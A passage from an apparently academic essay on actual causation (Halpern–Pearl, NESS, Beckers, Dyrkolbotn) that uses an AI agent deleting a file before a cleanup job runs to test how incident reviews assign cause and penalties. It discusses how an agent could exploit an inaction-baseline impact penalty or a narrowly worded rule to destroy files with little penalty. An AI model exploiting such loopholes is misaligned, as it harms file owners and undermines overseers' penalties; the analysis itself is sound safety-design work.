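Lewis answered such cases in 1986 by comparing processes. He argued that if an effect depends on its cause in one process, a second process that is just like the first in itself and obeys the same laws should have the same causal status. The agent's deletion at 01:00 happens exactly as it did on the quiet night, when the file's absence depended on it. The job's visit an hour later isn't part of that process, so on this view the agent is still a cause.

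In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's accurate throw would otherwise have broken it a moment later. Few people would call Billy's throw a cause.

A coarse model does not distinguish this case from the two marks. The equation G = A ∨ J also gives the right value for the late-preemption night, so any test that uses only that equation must treat the agent and the job alike. The variable L separates the cases because it records that the job ran and deleted nothing. Halpern's definition, for instance, relies on holding L at 0 while setting A to 0.

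### Two settings, one in force

Suppose a service deletes or keeps files according to a retention setting. The owner can write one for the whole account, the agent can write one for the folder, and the account-wide setting outranks the other. Both have written "delete", and the service removes the file at 03:00. Let B be the owner's setting and A the agent's, each with the values "delete", "keep" and "unset". Let E be the setting in force:

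E = B if B is not "unset"; otherwise E = A

G = 1 if E = "delete"; otherwise G = 0

| Intervention | E | G |
|---|---|---|
| A ← unset | delete | 1 |
| A ← keep | delete | 1 |
| B ← unset | delete | 1 |
| B ← keep | keep | 0 |

If the baseline is "unset", neither setting is a but-for cause. If the baseline is "keep", the owner's setting is a but-for cause and the agent's isn't. Provenance doesn't distinguish between the two settings, because the service reads both before it acts.

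Schaffer drew attention to cases like this in 2000 and called them trumping. In the best-known example, a major and a sergeant shout the same order at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, carry it out. Schaffer held that only the major's order causes them to act, even though the sergeant's order also reaches them in full. Preemption therefore need not cut any process short, and Lewis's comparison of processes can't distinguish the two orders. Lewis then proposed testing for influence, meaning whether altering the event in various ways would have altered the effect. The last two rows of the table show that changing the owner's setting can alter the result, and the rows above them show that changing the agent's setting can't.

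### Causing an outcome and answering for it

Someone deciding whether to penalise an agent could accept these arguments about causation and still object that the agent should not be penalised when the outcome did not depend on it. The owner had arranged for the job to remove the file at 02:00, so the agent's removing it earlier leaves the owner no worse off at 09:00. On this view, a penalty should reflect the difference the agent made.

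Penalties with an inaction baseline work this way. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a default course of action such as doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but that these are not side effects of the agent's actions because the agent doesn't cause them. This is convincing for an agent that stands by while the job deletes the file, but much less so for an agent that deletes the file itself at 01:00. Yet a comparison of states at 09:00 treats the two alike, and the only remaining difference is that the second agent made the file disappear an hour early.

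The 2018 paper illustrates this problem with an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the baseline is a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. By the same reasoning, an agent in a folder that the job will empty at 02:00 could destroy anything in it at 01:00 with almost no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say that it can be hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

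Excusing every action that made no difference to the outcome also fails when there are two offenders. If two agents each mark a file the owner needs for deletion without permission, each operator can truthfully say that the file would have been deleted anyway. Both then escape a charge, though the owner lost the file only because of what the two agents did. One could charge the pair jointly, but that gives up testing each agent's action separately.

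The claim that nothing depended on the agent is a prediction. The job might have failed that night, or the owner might have placed a hold at 01:30, but the agent's deletion at 01:00 removed those chances. The objection is strongest when the other event was practically certain. Even then, it affects how large a loss to attribute to the agent, not whether the agent was a cause, and it does not excuse a deletion that the agent had no permission to make.

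### Presuming that a candidate is a cause

Telling preemption from overdetermination matters in practice, because the job is a cause of the file's absence in one case and not in the other. Dyrkolbotn defines both in a way that does not presuppose any particular theory of causation. The theory is an input, which supplies a set of recognised causes for each model and outcome. The definitions are:

- An overdetermining cause is one that the theory recognises although it fails the but-for test.
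- A putative cause is an event that would pass the but-for test in some altered version of the model. One may change the values of recognised causes and hold other variables at their actual values, but the event itself must stay as it was.
- A preempted cause is a putative cause that the theory does not recognise.

"Overdetermining" is wider here than in ordinary usage, since it also covers the agent's deletion in the preemption cases.

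A theory may recognise the agent's command and its removal of the file as causes on the late-preemption night, but not the job's run. The run is still a putative cause, because with A set to 0 the job finds and deletes the file, which would survive without the run. The run is therefore a preempted cause under that theory.

Dyrkolbotn's principle of presumption limits when a theory may exclude a putative cause. In every altered version where the putative cause passes the but-for test, some variable that is not itself a recognised cause must differ from its actual value. That variable is the independent evidence for the exclusion. In the late-preemption model, it is L, which was 0 that night and is 1 in the altered versions. The job deleted nothing, so the theory may exclude the job's run as a cause.

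The night with two marks has no such variable. Suppose a theory recognised only the agent's mark as a cause. Setting A to 0 makes the job's mark a but-for cause and changes nothing outside the recognised causes, so under the principle the job's mark counts as well. The agent's mark can't serve as evidence against the job's mark, because one could equally cite the job's mark against the agent's.

Dyrkolbotn motivates the principle with unequal doses of poison. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Julie's act is a cause and Jane's is not. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane's act would be part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's causal role shouldn't depend on which options Julie had, and that nothing in the model blocks Jane's poison. If two people who each give 99% of a lethal dose replace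 Julie, Jane's act is again part of a cause, although her share of the poison is now smaller. A sweep that removes a file once its marks add up to 100 points would raise the same problem if the agent's mark were worth 50 points and the job's mark 100.

The principle places the burden of proof on whoever claims that a candidate was preempted. This suits incident reviews, where each party has an interest in arguing that another acted first. But the principle applies to the variables in a model, and an investigator still has to find out their values. If the job's log records only that its run finished, L could be 0 or 1. An investigator who leaves L out for lack of evidence will have to count the job as a cause, even if it found an empty folder. Poor records therefore lead to too many causes under this principle, while the but-for test gives too few even when records are good. Dyrkolbotn offers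 the principle as a constraint on theories, not as a new definition, and knows of no widely endorsed theory in the Halpern–Pearl framework that satisfies it.

### Overdetermination in labelled transition systems

A causal model represents both a deletion and the resulting absence as values of variables. *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) instead distinguishes events from states. A labelled transition system is a graph of possible states of the world, in which each arrow from one state to the next is labelled with the set of events that occur together at that step. A policy specifies which events occur in each state at each time, including in states that never came about.

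Their definition of overdetermination compares four runs. The outcome occurs in the actual run, still occurs if either of two earlier events is removed alone, and does not occur if both are removed. Checking one pair takes time proportional to the number of time steps. Searching a whole night takes longer, because 1,000 recorded events form about 500,000 pairs.

Sarmiento and colleagues then sort the cases by causal paths, which are sequences of events in which each helps to trigger the next. If the path from one of the two events breaks off, the case is preemption. It is early if a step on the other path breaks it and late if the outcome event itself does. If both paths run to the end, the type depends on whether they bring about the outcome through the same condition and whether they finish together. The folder's marks show how small the differences can be:

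| How the marks work | Type |
|---|---|
| Each actor has its own mark; both mark at the same time | Synchronous duplicative |
| Each actor has its own mark; the agent marks before the job | Asynchronous duplicative |
| One shared mark; both set it at the same time | Symmetric |
| One shared mark; the job sets it again after the agent | Trumping |
| One shared mark; the job skips files that already have it | Early preemption |

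Under the but-for test, neither mark is a cause in any of these rows. But whether the job is a cause may depend on one line of its code, which either sets the mark again when it is already there or skips the file.

The wording of the outcome can also change how a case is classified. The definition requires the same outcome event at the same time step in all the runs where it occurs. "The file disappears" does not qualify on the late-preemption night, since that happens at 01:00 with the agent and at 02:00 without it. "The 09:00 check finds no file" does qualify. With that outcome, though, the case becomes early preemption, because the agent's deletion, not the check, stops the job from deleting the file. The job is preempted under either label. Sarmiento and colleagues report the same shift in Halpern's treatment of Suzy and Billy, where adding two variables turns late preemption into early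 preemption.

Of these categories, philosophers disagree most about trumping. Ned Hall and Laurie Paul think that such cases are symmetric overdetermination or late preemption "in disguise". Sarmiento and colleagues keep trumping as a separate type, closer to overdetermination, and define it by time, as a case where two paths reach the same condition and one finishes earlier. That definition leaves out rank. If the agent writes the folder's setting on Monday and the owner writes the higher-ranking account-wide one on Tuesday, the agent's path is the earlier one, although the owner's setting is in force. A model of the two settings would have to represent rank separately, for example by making the setting in force its own condition.

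Sarmiento and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the typology. It covers two events at a time, assumes one path from each, and applies only to events that one can remove without replacing them. It also requires a policy for every actor in situations that never arose. The cleanup job's code provides its policy, but an investigator would have to estimate the policy of the owner or another agent.

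## The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Dyrkolbotn's test for preemption takes a theory of causation as its starting point. The Halpern–Pearl theory has three versions, known as the original (2001), updated (2005) and modified (2015) definitions. Under each of them, an event or set of events X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in model M and context u, if it meets three conditions:

- AC1, occurrence: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate and the outcome both occurred.
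- AC2, dependence: under some permitted contingency, φ would have been false if X had had another value. A contingency is a choice of values for other variables in the model.
- AC3, minimality: no smaller subset of the events in X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The versions differ only in which contingencies AC2 permits. AC1 excludes the job's run as a cause in early preemption, because the job did not run that night. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. If the agent deleted the file on the quiet night and also renamed another one, "deleting and renaming" would satisfy AC2, since the file would be there if the agent had done neither. But the deletion by itself satisfies AC2, so the pair is not a cause. In Halpern and Pearl's example, lighting a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire without AC3.

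### The original version and its repair

On the night with two marks, where G = A ∨ J, neither mark passes the but-for test. The file's absence would depend on A if J were 0, and the original definition permits that supposition, even though J was in fact 1. It divides the modelled variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and requires values x′ and w such that:

AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

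In words, the but-for test succeeds once the variables in W have the values w, whether or not they had those values that night.

This requirement alone would let in too much. In late preemption, if one supposes that the agent did nothing, the file's absence depends on the job, so the job's run would count as a cause even though it found nothing to delete. The original definition therefore adds a requirement that the candidate be sufficient:

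AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

Here z denotes the actual values of the variables in Z. In words, once X is back at its actual value, the outcome must occur under the same contingency, even if one also returns any of the other variables in Z to their actual values. Halpern and Pearl think of Z as the active causal process from the candidate to the outcome.

In the late-preemption model, R = A and G = R ∨ L, and the job deletes the file (L = 1) only if it runs (J = 1) and the agent has not already removed the file (R = 0). If A is put in W and set to 0, G depends on J, so the job's run satisfies AC2(a). AC2(b) requires G to remain 1 when J is set back to 1 and L to its actual value, 0, with A still at 0. But R and L are then both 0, so G = 0 and the condition fails. No other division of the variables works either. The agent's deletion satisfies both AC2(a)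 and AC2(b) when J is in W and set to 0.

Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the original definition. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Intuitively, loading the unused gun didn't cause the death, but it counts as a cause under the original definition.

The same thing can happen in the folder. Suppose the job removes only marked files. The agent marks the file, but the job is switched off that night, and the owner then deletes the file by hand. Let J = 1 if the job runs and O = 1 if the owner deletes the file:

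G = (A ∧ J) ∨ O

That night A = 1, J = 0 and O = 1. With J and O in W, we can consider the contingency in which the job ran and the owner did nothing. The file is then absent if the agent marked it and present if not, so the agent's mark counts as a cause of the absence. This contingency takes away the owner's action, which actually removed the file, and adds the job run that the mark needed to have any effect.

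The updated definition keeps AC2(a) and replaces AC2(b) with a stricter condition:

AC2(bᵘ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

In words, the candidate must be sufficient for the outcome even if we make only some of the changes in the contingency. In the folder example, we can set O to 0 and leave J at its actual value of 0. The file then remains despite the agent's mark, so the mark is not a cause. Loading the unused gun is not a cause for the same reason.

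### The modified version

Critics found further cases that the updated definition handles badly. In one, an assassin has poison but decides not to use it, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Under both the original and updated definitions it did, because the victim would have needed the antidote to survive if the assassin had used the poison.

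A similar case arises with the folder. The job is switched off for the night, the agent places a hold anyway, and the file is there at 09:00. Both early definitions count the hold as a cause of the file's presence, because they allow us to suppose that the job ran, in which case the file would have been removed without the hold.

Halpern and Hitchcock had proposed to exclude contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. That may be enough for the assassin case, but not for the folder case. The job runs on most nights, so supposing that it ran makes the night more normal, and the contingency isn't excluded. Schumacher raised a similar difficulty, in which an engineer diverts a train from one track to another and both tracks lead to the same place. If both tracks are blocked, the diversion is a cause of the train's failure to arrive under the early definitions, because one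 may suppose that the original track was clear. Clear tracks are more normal than blocked ones, so the proposal doesn't exclude this contingency either.

The early definitions can count a losing candidate's voters as causes of the winner's victory. If candidate 1 beats candidate 2 by 17 votes to 2, only the winner's 17 voters are causes. If a third candidate stands and gets no votes, candidate 2's voters become causes too. This is because if eight of the winner's voters had chosen candidate 3, the count would have been 9 to 2 to 8, and one of candidate 2's voters could have produced a tie by switching to candidate 3. The victory would then have depended on that voter not switching.

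Halpern acknowledges that one can deal with most such cases by ranking contingencies by normality or by adding variables to the model, but he doesn't always find these remedies satisfactory. The modified definition instead allows an investigator to hold other variables at the values they actually had, and nothing else. There must be a set W of variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that:

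AC2(aᵐ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

The formula looks like AC2(a), but w must now be the actual values of W. No sufficiency condition is needed, because setting X back to its actual value while W is also at its actual values reproduces what happened that night. The combination (W, w, x′) is called a witness. It consists of the variables held fixed, their actual values, and the alternative value of X, which together show that the outcome depends on X. If W is empty, the test is the ordinary but-for test.

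With the job kept off, the file is there with or without the agent's hold, so the hold alone is not a cause of its presence. The file would disappear if the hold were removed and the job switched on, but neither change would be enough by itself. The hold and the job's being off are therefore a cause together, and each is part of that cause. Halpern finds the corresponding verdict on the antidote not so unreasonable, though he grants that intuitions may differ. In the election, any eight of the winner's voters are together a cause of the victory, because the count would have been 9 to 10 if all eight had chosen candidate 2. Candidate 2's own voters are not part of any cause.

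### The agent and the job on the late-preemption night

The modified definition gives a short argument for the agent's deletion. Hold L at 0, its actual value, and set A to 0:

| | A | J | R | L | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0, L held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the file exists at 09:00, so the agent's deletion is a cause. The witness consists of L, its value 0 and the alternative A = 0.

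No witness exists for the job's run. With J set to 0, A is still 1, so R and G are also 1. Holding A, R, L or G at its actual value changes nothing, because each already has that value. The job's run isn't part of a larger cause either, because every set of events whose change would bring the file back contains the agent's deletion, its removal of the file or the absence itself, and each of these passes the test alone.

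In the last row, the job runs, finds an unprotected file and leaves it alone, which could not happen if the job were working. The row removes the backup from the comparison and doesn't predict what would have happened without the agent. Halpern defends it by pointing to how people ordinarily argue. People who say that Suzy broke the bottle, and Billy didn't, point out that her rock hit it and his did not.

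An action can be a cause in this sense even if the outcome would have been the same had the agent done nothing. Halpern and Pearl also give a way to compare an action with a specific alternative. On one of their readings, "X = x rather than X = x′ caused φ" is true only if X = x is a cause of φ and φ would have been false had X been x′, with nothing else held fixed. On this reading, deleting the file rather than placing a hold caused its absence at 09:00, but deleting it rather than leaving it alone did not.

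One can also contrast outcomes by replacing ¬φ in AC2(a) with an alternative outcome φ′. The agent's deletion caused the file to disappear at 01:00 rather than at 02:00. An incident report could therefore record both that the agent caused the file's absence and that the owner was no worse off at 09:00 than if the agent had left the file alone.

### Two marks and a rule against causing deletion

When the agent and the job both mark the file, each mark is a cause under the original and updated definitions. For the agent's mark, W contains J, which is set to 0. The modified definition doesn't allow this, because it keeps the variables in W at their actual values and J was 1. With J at 1, setting A to 0 leaves G at 1, so the agent's mark is not a cause by itself, and neither is the job's. Setting both A and J to 0 gives G = 0, so the two marks together are a single cause, and each mark is part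 of it.

If the sweep instead removed only files that both actors had marked, the equation would be G = A ∧ J. Each mark would then be a but-for cause, and so a cause under every version. Halpern thinks the modified definition is arguably better in that it distinguishes the two situations, though he also sees an arguable advantage in the early definitions' calling each event a cause.

Suppose the agent must follow the rule "do not cause a deletion". Under the early definitions, it breaks the rule by marking the file. Under a strict reading of the modified definition, its mark is only part of a cause, so it has kept the rule. If the job is subject to the same rule, it has kept it too, even though the file was deleted. On this reading, an agent that knew the job would mark the file could mark it too without breaking the rule, but an agent whose mark was necessary for the deletion would break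 it.

Anyone who adopts the modified definition should therefore write the rule as "do not be a cause, or part of a cause, of a deletion". Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his definition. The wider wording still excludes the job on the late-preemption night. However, the rule needs an exception for authorised deletions, because the agent's mark is just as much a part of the cause when the owner asked the agent to mark the file.

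### How the verdicts compare

Halpern showed that if a single event is a but-for cause, it is a cause under all three versions, with W empty. The versions therefore disagree only over events that fail the but-for test, and reviewers of an incident with a clear but-for cause can name it without choosing a version.

The other result is that any event that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original and updated ones. The proof uses the other events in that cause as the contingency. For the pair of marks, J goes into W with the value 0, and G then depends on A. The sufficiency condition follows from minimality, because if the file could still be there with A at 1 and J at 0, the job's mark would have been a cause alone and the pair would not have been minimal.

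The reverse does not hold, as the folder's cases show:

| What happened | Candidate | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent can delete the file, and it does | Agent's deletion | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Agent deletes the file, job arrives later | Agent's deletion | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Agent deletes the file, job arrives later | Job's run | No | No | No |
| Agent and job both mark the file | Agent's mark | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
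| Agent marks the file, job is off, owner deletes it | Agent's mark | Cause | No | No |
| Job is off, agent places a hold, file survives | Agent's hold | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Owner's and agent's settings both say "delete", owner's outranks | Agent's setting | Cause | Cause | No |

In the last case, the early definitions let us suppose that the owner's setting was "unset", and the agent's setting then decides the outcome. Halpern and Pearl accept the corresponding verdict on the major and the sergeant. Contrary to Schaffer's view, both orders cause the advance in the model they consider most obvious. They add that in a model where the major's order blocks the sergeant's, only the major's order is a cause.

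Under the modified definition, the owner's setting is a cause by itself, because the owner could have written "keep", and the agent's setting is not part of any cause. But if the owner could only write "delete" or leave the setting unset, neither setting would be a cause by itself, and the two together would be a cause that includes the agent's setting. Dyrkolbotn criticised this kind of dependence on another actor's options in the case of the unequal poison doses.

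### Searching a long log

Under every version of the definition, showing that an event is a cause requires finding a suitable contingency, and the number of candidates grows very fast with the number of variables. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) classifies the difficulty of this problem for the updated definition and cites earlier results for the original one. Halpern classified it for the modified definition.

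| Definition | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete if all variables have two values, Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general | Same, since causes are always single events |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. For a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution seems to require solving another problem of NP difficulty. The D classes combine a search for a solution to one problem with a proof that another problem has none. For example, showing that a set of events is a cause under the modified definition requires finding a witness for the set (AC2) and proving that no smaller subset of it has one (AC3).

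In a model with 20 two-valued variables besides the candidate, the modified definition allows 2²⁰, or about a million, possible witnesses, because each variable is either held or not. Each witness can be tested by solving the equations once. Under the original definition, a variable can be in Z, in W with the value 0, or in W with the value 1, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, contingencies. The updated definition has the same number of contingencies, and AC2(bᵘ) can require up to a million further checks for each.

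Under the modified definition, each extra variable doubles the number of tests, so an investigator couldn't test every combination of events in a log with thousands of entries. Usually only the variables on a path from the candidate to the outcome need to be held at their actual values. A variable that the candidate can't affect keeps its actual value anyway, and one that can't affect the outcome is irrelevant. If 12 of 10,000 logged events lie on such a path, 4,096 tests are enough. A provenance graph can help to find these events, but the list must also include events that could have happened and didn't. For example, the variable L, which resolves the late-preemption case, represents a deletion that the job never made, so no log entry records it.

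Causes made up of several events are harder to narrow down. If three actors mark the same file, the cause under the modified definition is the set of all three marks, and a log of 1,000 events contains about 166 million possible triples. An investigator can avoid most of the search by starting with the marks on that file instead of the whole log.

For models with two-valued variables and no circular dependence, *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) translates the question of whether an event is a cause into a Boolean satisfiability problem, the problem of determining whether some assignment of true and false values makes a formula true. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems. According to the paper, the difficulty of the definitions had led other researchers to restrict them, for instance to single events or to models with one equation. Neither approach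 removes the worst-case difficulty. Someone must also write the equations first, which for a busy folder may take longer than the search.

### No proof that a definition is right

Halpern concedes that he knows of no way to argue convincingly that one definition of actual causation is the right one, and that the most anyone can hope to show is that a definition is useful. In 2005, Halpern and Pearl similarly proposed judging a definition by its intuitive appeal and how well it handles examples.

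By that standard, the modified definition does well but not perfectly. Halpern discusses cases that it can handle only with the help of normality, and others have used similar cases to argue for different kinds of definition. The standard is also weak when intuitions conflict. For example, people disagree about whether each of the two marks is a cause or only the pair is, and examples can't show which answer is correct.

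An incident review panel should choose which version of the definition to use before looking at the facts. For the night with two marks, a panel that chose afterwards could report either that the agent caused the deletion or that it did not, and cite a published definition in support.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, tries to avoid arguing from competing intuitions. He notes that the debate has focused on how to ignore a backup process, such as the cleanup job, and almost never on why anyone should want to. He bases his definition on its purpose, which is to help people communicate and learn causal models. The definition also covers models in which the same conditions can lead to different results.

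### Equations that leave room for chance

The Halpern–Pearl definitions assume that the context and the equations together fix every value. If the context includes the language model's random draw, that draw must determine both what the agent did and what it would have done under any other instruction. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, considers it too strong to assume that what would have happened otherwise is also fixed. For example, if an untreated patient doesn't recover, a deterministic model must specify whether treatment would have worked for that patient. He would rather leave both answers possible.

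His equations therefore give a set of possible values where the standard ones give a single value. Let I = 1 if the owner asks the agent to tidy the folder and I = 0 if the owner only wants a summary:

A ∈ {0, 1} if I = 1; A = 0 if I = 0

An agent told to tidy the folder may or may not delete the file, and an agent told to summarise it never does.

Such a model needs a rule for which values to keep when one supposes a change. Under Beckers's rule, a variable keeps its actual value if all its inputs keep theirs. Suppose the owner asked for tidying and the agent deleted the file. If the job had been switched off, the agent would have had the same instruction, so under this rule it would have made the same choice. Without the rule, the agent could have chosen differently, and "if the job had been off, the file might have survived" could be true merely because the agent's behaviour is random.

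*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) uses a different rule, on which an intervention can reopen the outcome even if it sets a variable to the value it already had. Suppose Alice flips a coin and it lands heads. On Beckers's account, "if Alice had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads" is true. Under the 2023 paper's rule, it might have landed tails. The paper argues that only its own version preserves the predictive power of causal statements. Beckers replies that a sentence about what a new flip would do is a prediction about the future, not a counterfactual about this flip. Beckers's reading fits better when the question is what caused a past deletion. Running the agent again from the same starting point, however, gives a new draw, so it tests what a new run would do.

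When several results are possible, counterfactual dependence also needs a new definition. Beckers defines an outcome as depending on an event if the outcome might have been different had the event been different, even if it wouldn't certainly have been. This condition is easy to meet when an agent is unpredictable. Suppose the agent may delete or keep the file under either instruction. If the model has an arrow from the instruction (I) to the agent's choice (A), then changing the instruction might have saved the file, even if the agent deletes files equally often under both. Without the arrow, changing the instruction leaves the agent's choice as it was, so the outcome doesn't depend on the instruction. Beckers shows that experiments establishing only which results are possible can't settle whether to draw the arrow, because both models allow the same results.

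Probabilities give a finer answer. Suppose that tests show the agent deleting such a file in 30% of runs when told to tidy and in 20% when told to summarise, and that on the night in question it was told to tidy and deleted the file. How likely is it that the file would have survived a request for a summary? In a deterministic model, the answer depends on how far the draws that lead to deletion under the two instructions overlap:

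| Assumption | Chance that the file would have survived |
|---|---|
| Every draw that deletes when summarising also deletes when tidying | 10/30, about 33% |
| No draw deletes under both instructions | 100% |
| The changed instruction brings a new draw (Beckers) | 80% |

Which row is right can't be determined from the tests alone. The single figure in the last row comes from the assumption that a changed input means an independent choice. If the agent deletes files because of something the model leaves out, such as the word "temp" in their names, the same files would be at risk under both instructions and 80% would be too high.

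To define actual causation, Beckers adds simplified versions of the model. One may remove an arrow and let chance take over the role of the missing variable. Each removal must break a link between a variable and one of its possible effects, must not destroy any dependence that held in the actual case, and must add as few new dependences as possible. An event is an actual cause if the outcome counterfactually depends on it in some such simplification. On the late-preemption night, removing the arrow from L to G gives:

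G = 1 if R = 1; otherwise G ∈ {0, 1}

If the agent had not deleted the file, R would be 0 and the file might have been there, so the deletion is a cause. There is no longer a causal path from the job's run to G. These results match those of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, but the last row of the earlier table, where a working job leaves the file alone, no longer needs special permission.

Beckers takes the simplified models seriously because people are rarely certain of the full one. The full model is only the simplest that fits the evidence. A model with fewer arrows and more chance also fits, though it becomes less plausible with each arrow removed. This is a good reason when an investigator knows an actor's behaviour only from tests, as with another agent. It is weaker for a cleanup job whose code anyone can read, because nobody seriously doubts that a file is gone after the job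 deletes it.

*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) notes that very few studies deal with causation in nondeterministic systems. It questions whether Beckers's models can represent everything that matters when a situation develops through a series of actions, and instead uses the situation calculus, a logic for describing actions and their results.

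## Definitions based on sufficiency and on the order of actions

Under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it once certain other variables have suitable values. In a second family of definitions, an event is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Definitions in a third family work directly on a log of actions and identify the main cause as the action after which the outcome became true and stayed true.

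### The NESS test

The first family of definitions comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Beckers (2020) notes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that many legal texts still officially endorse the but-for test despite its known failures. In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed an alternative, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, building on Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). Under this test, a condition was a cause of an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it.

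On the night when the agent and the job both mark the file and the sweep removes anything marked, the set containing only the agent's mark is sufficient for the file's removal. Without the mark, that set is empty and no longer sufficient. The agent's mark is therefore a cause, and so is the job's. Wright calls this weak necessity because the event has to be necessary only for the sufficiency of one set, even if other sufficient sets exist. The but-for test requires what he calls strong necessity.

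If the sweep removed only files with both marks, the sufficient set would contain both marks, and each would again be a cause. Each mark is therefore a cause on both nights under the NESS test, whereas under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition each is a cause on the second night but only part of a cause on the first.

Wright also requires the sufficiency to be causal. If the job's log contains a correct entry reading "deleted", it follows that the file is gone, but the entry did not remove it. He counts a set of conditions as causally sufficient only if it satisfies the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the outcome, and such laws run only from cause to effect.

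### From NESS to Counterfactual NESS

Wright opposes counterfactual analyses of causation and doubts that structural equations can help. Beckers replies that an equation can be read as a bundle of causal laws. The equation G = A ∨ J, for example, contains the law "if A = 1 then G = 1" and the law "if J = 1 then G = 1". A set of values is then sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation yields it whatever values the other variables have. With this, Beckers states the NESS test in two steps:

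- C = c directly NESS-causes E = e if there are actual values W = w such that C = c and W = w together are sufficient for E = e, and W = w alone is not.
- C = c NESS-causes E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

In the late-preemption model, the agent's command (A = 1) directly NESS-causes the removal (R = 1), which directly NESS-causes the absence (G = 1), so the command is a cause. No such chain starts from the job's run, because the run could affect only L, the job's own deletion, and R = 1 is sufficient by itself to keep L at 0.

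The plain NESS test gives a bad result on a night when the agent does nothing and the job deletes the file. A = 0 leads to R = 0. Together with the job's run, R = 0 leads to L = 1, and L = 1 leads to G = 1. Every link is a direct NESS cause, so by this test the agent caused the file's absence by leaving it alone. In the bottle example, the test likewise implies that Suzy's not throwing caused the bottle to break, which Beckers calls unacceptable.

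Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a definition that deals with this by adding a counterfactual condition. An event is a cause if it NESS-causes the outcome and some alternative to it would not have done so. The idle agent is no longer a cause, because deleting the file would also have NESS-caused its absence. But on the late-preemption night, doing nothing would also have NESS-caused the absence, so the agent's deletion isn't a cause either. Beckers and Vennekens defended such verdicts by appealing to probability and timing, though Beckers later found those arguments less compelling than changing the condition.

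His Counterfactual NESS definition compares the paths along which the outcome comes about:

| What the agent does | Chain of NESS causes |
|---|---|
| Deletes the file | A → R → G |
| Does nothing | A → R → L → G |

An event is a cause if it NESS-causes the outcome along some path and some alternative would not have NESS-caused it using only variables on that path. When the agent deletes the file, the path contains R. Doing nothing leads to the file's absence only through L, which isn't on that path, so the deletion is a cause. When the agent does nothing, the path contains R and L. Deleting the file would have led to its absence through R alone, so the inaction is not a cause. Beckers proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition.

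### Twelve definitions compared

Judea Pearl originally motivated his own account of causation with the NESS idea, but the later Halpern–Pearl papers mostly argued from examples. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers goes back to the idea and derives definitions from it systematically. He distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency:

- **Weak:** the outcome follows if one sets the events to their values and lets every other variable follow its equation.
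- **Direct:** the outcome follows whatever values one gives to all the other variables.
- **Strong:** the events fix the values of a network of variables that includes the outcome, whatever values one gives to variables outside the network.

Each kind of sufficiency can apply in every context or only in the actual one, which gives six notions. "Necessary" can mean that the set is no longer sufficient if the event has some other value, or that it is no longer sufficient without the event. Combining these choices gives twelve definitions.

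One of the twelve definitions is impossible to satisfy, and several others are equivalent, so six remain. One of these is exactly the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, while the original and updated versions match none of the twelve. Deriving the modified version this way is a better argument for it than a list of examples, because it shows that the definition follows from a general idea of what a cause is.

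Beckers rejects four of the other five definitions. One counts only the immediate inputs of the outcome's equation as causes, and another misses some but-for causes. A third counts a preempted event as a cause, such as the job's run on the late-preemption night. The fourth counts an engineer's flip of a railway switch as a cause of a train's arrival even though both tracks lead to the station.

He recommends the remaining definition. Under it, an event X = x is a cause of an outcome if two conditions hold. First, X = x together with some actual values W = w is strongly sufficient for the outcome along a network. Second, for some alternative value x′, X = x′ with the same W = w is not sufficient for the outcome along any part of that network.

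This definition mostly agrees with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, but it differs when one actor copies another. Suppose the owner marks the file, the agent marks whatever the owner marks, and the sweep removes anything marked:

A = O

G = A ∨ O

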